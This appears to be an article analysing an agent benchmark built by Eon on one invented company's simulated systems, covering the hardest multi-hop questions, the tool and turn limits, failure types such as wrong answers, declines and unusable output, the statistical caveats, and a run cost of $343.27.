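To answer one of the hardest questions, the agent has to find the total call time of the customer with the largest open sales opportunities. It must add up the opportunities for each customer, pick the largest total, find that customer's calls in another system and add up their lengths. On another question, no model ever gave the correct median time for resolving a support ticket.

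The agents that produced these results, which resemble those from 2018, worked under tight limits. They could list the available systems, look up their tools and call them, but they couldn't run code. They also had to find which of about 290 operations they needed, within 25 turns and 40 tool calls, and each response was cut off at 8,000 characters. Finding the longest call is very laborious for a model that sees a few records at a time, though it is easy for a program that can read them all. Extracting the records to SQL would avoid this problem.

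The models' failures also point to these limits. Of the 330 unsuccessful runs, only 119 ended in a wrong answer. In 99 the model said it couldn't answer an answerable question, and in 112 it gave no usable answer. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall accuracy at 76.8%, never gave a wrong answer. When it failed, it either declined or ran out of room.

The scores for each kind of question are also very rough. Each question was run 27 times, and one correct answer in 27 is 3.7%, so the multi-hop score may be based on very few questions. The company Eon created the benchmark, built its simulated products, wrote the questions and ran the test. All 33 questions are about one invented company. Only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were large enough to be reliable.

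The 891 runs cost $343.27, or about 39 cents each. At that price, repeating the test with a code tool and a larger budget would be cheap, and would show how many of the superlative and temporal failures remain.
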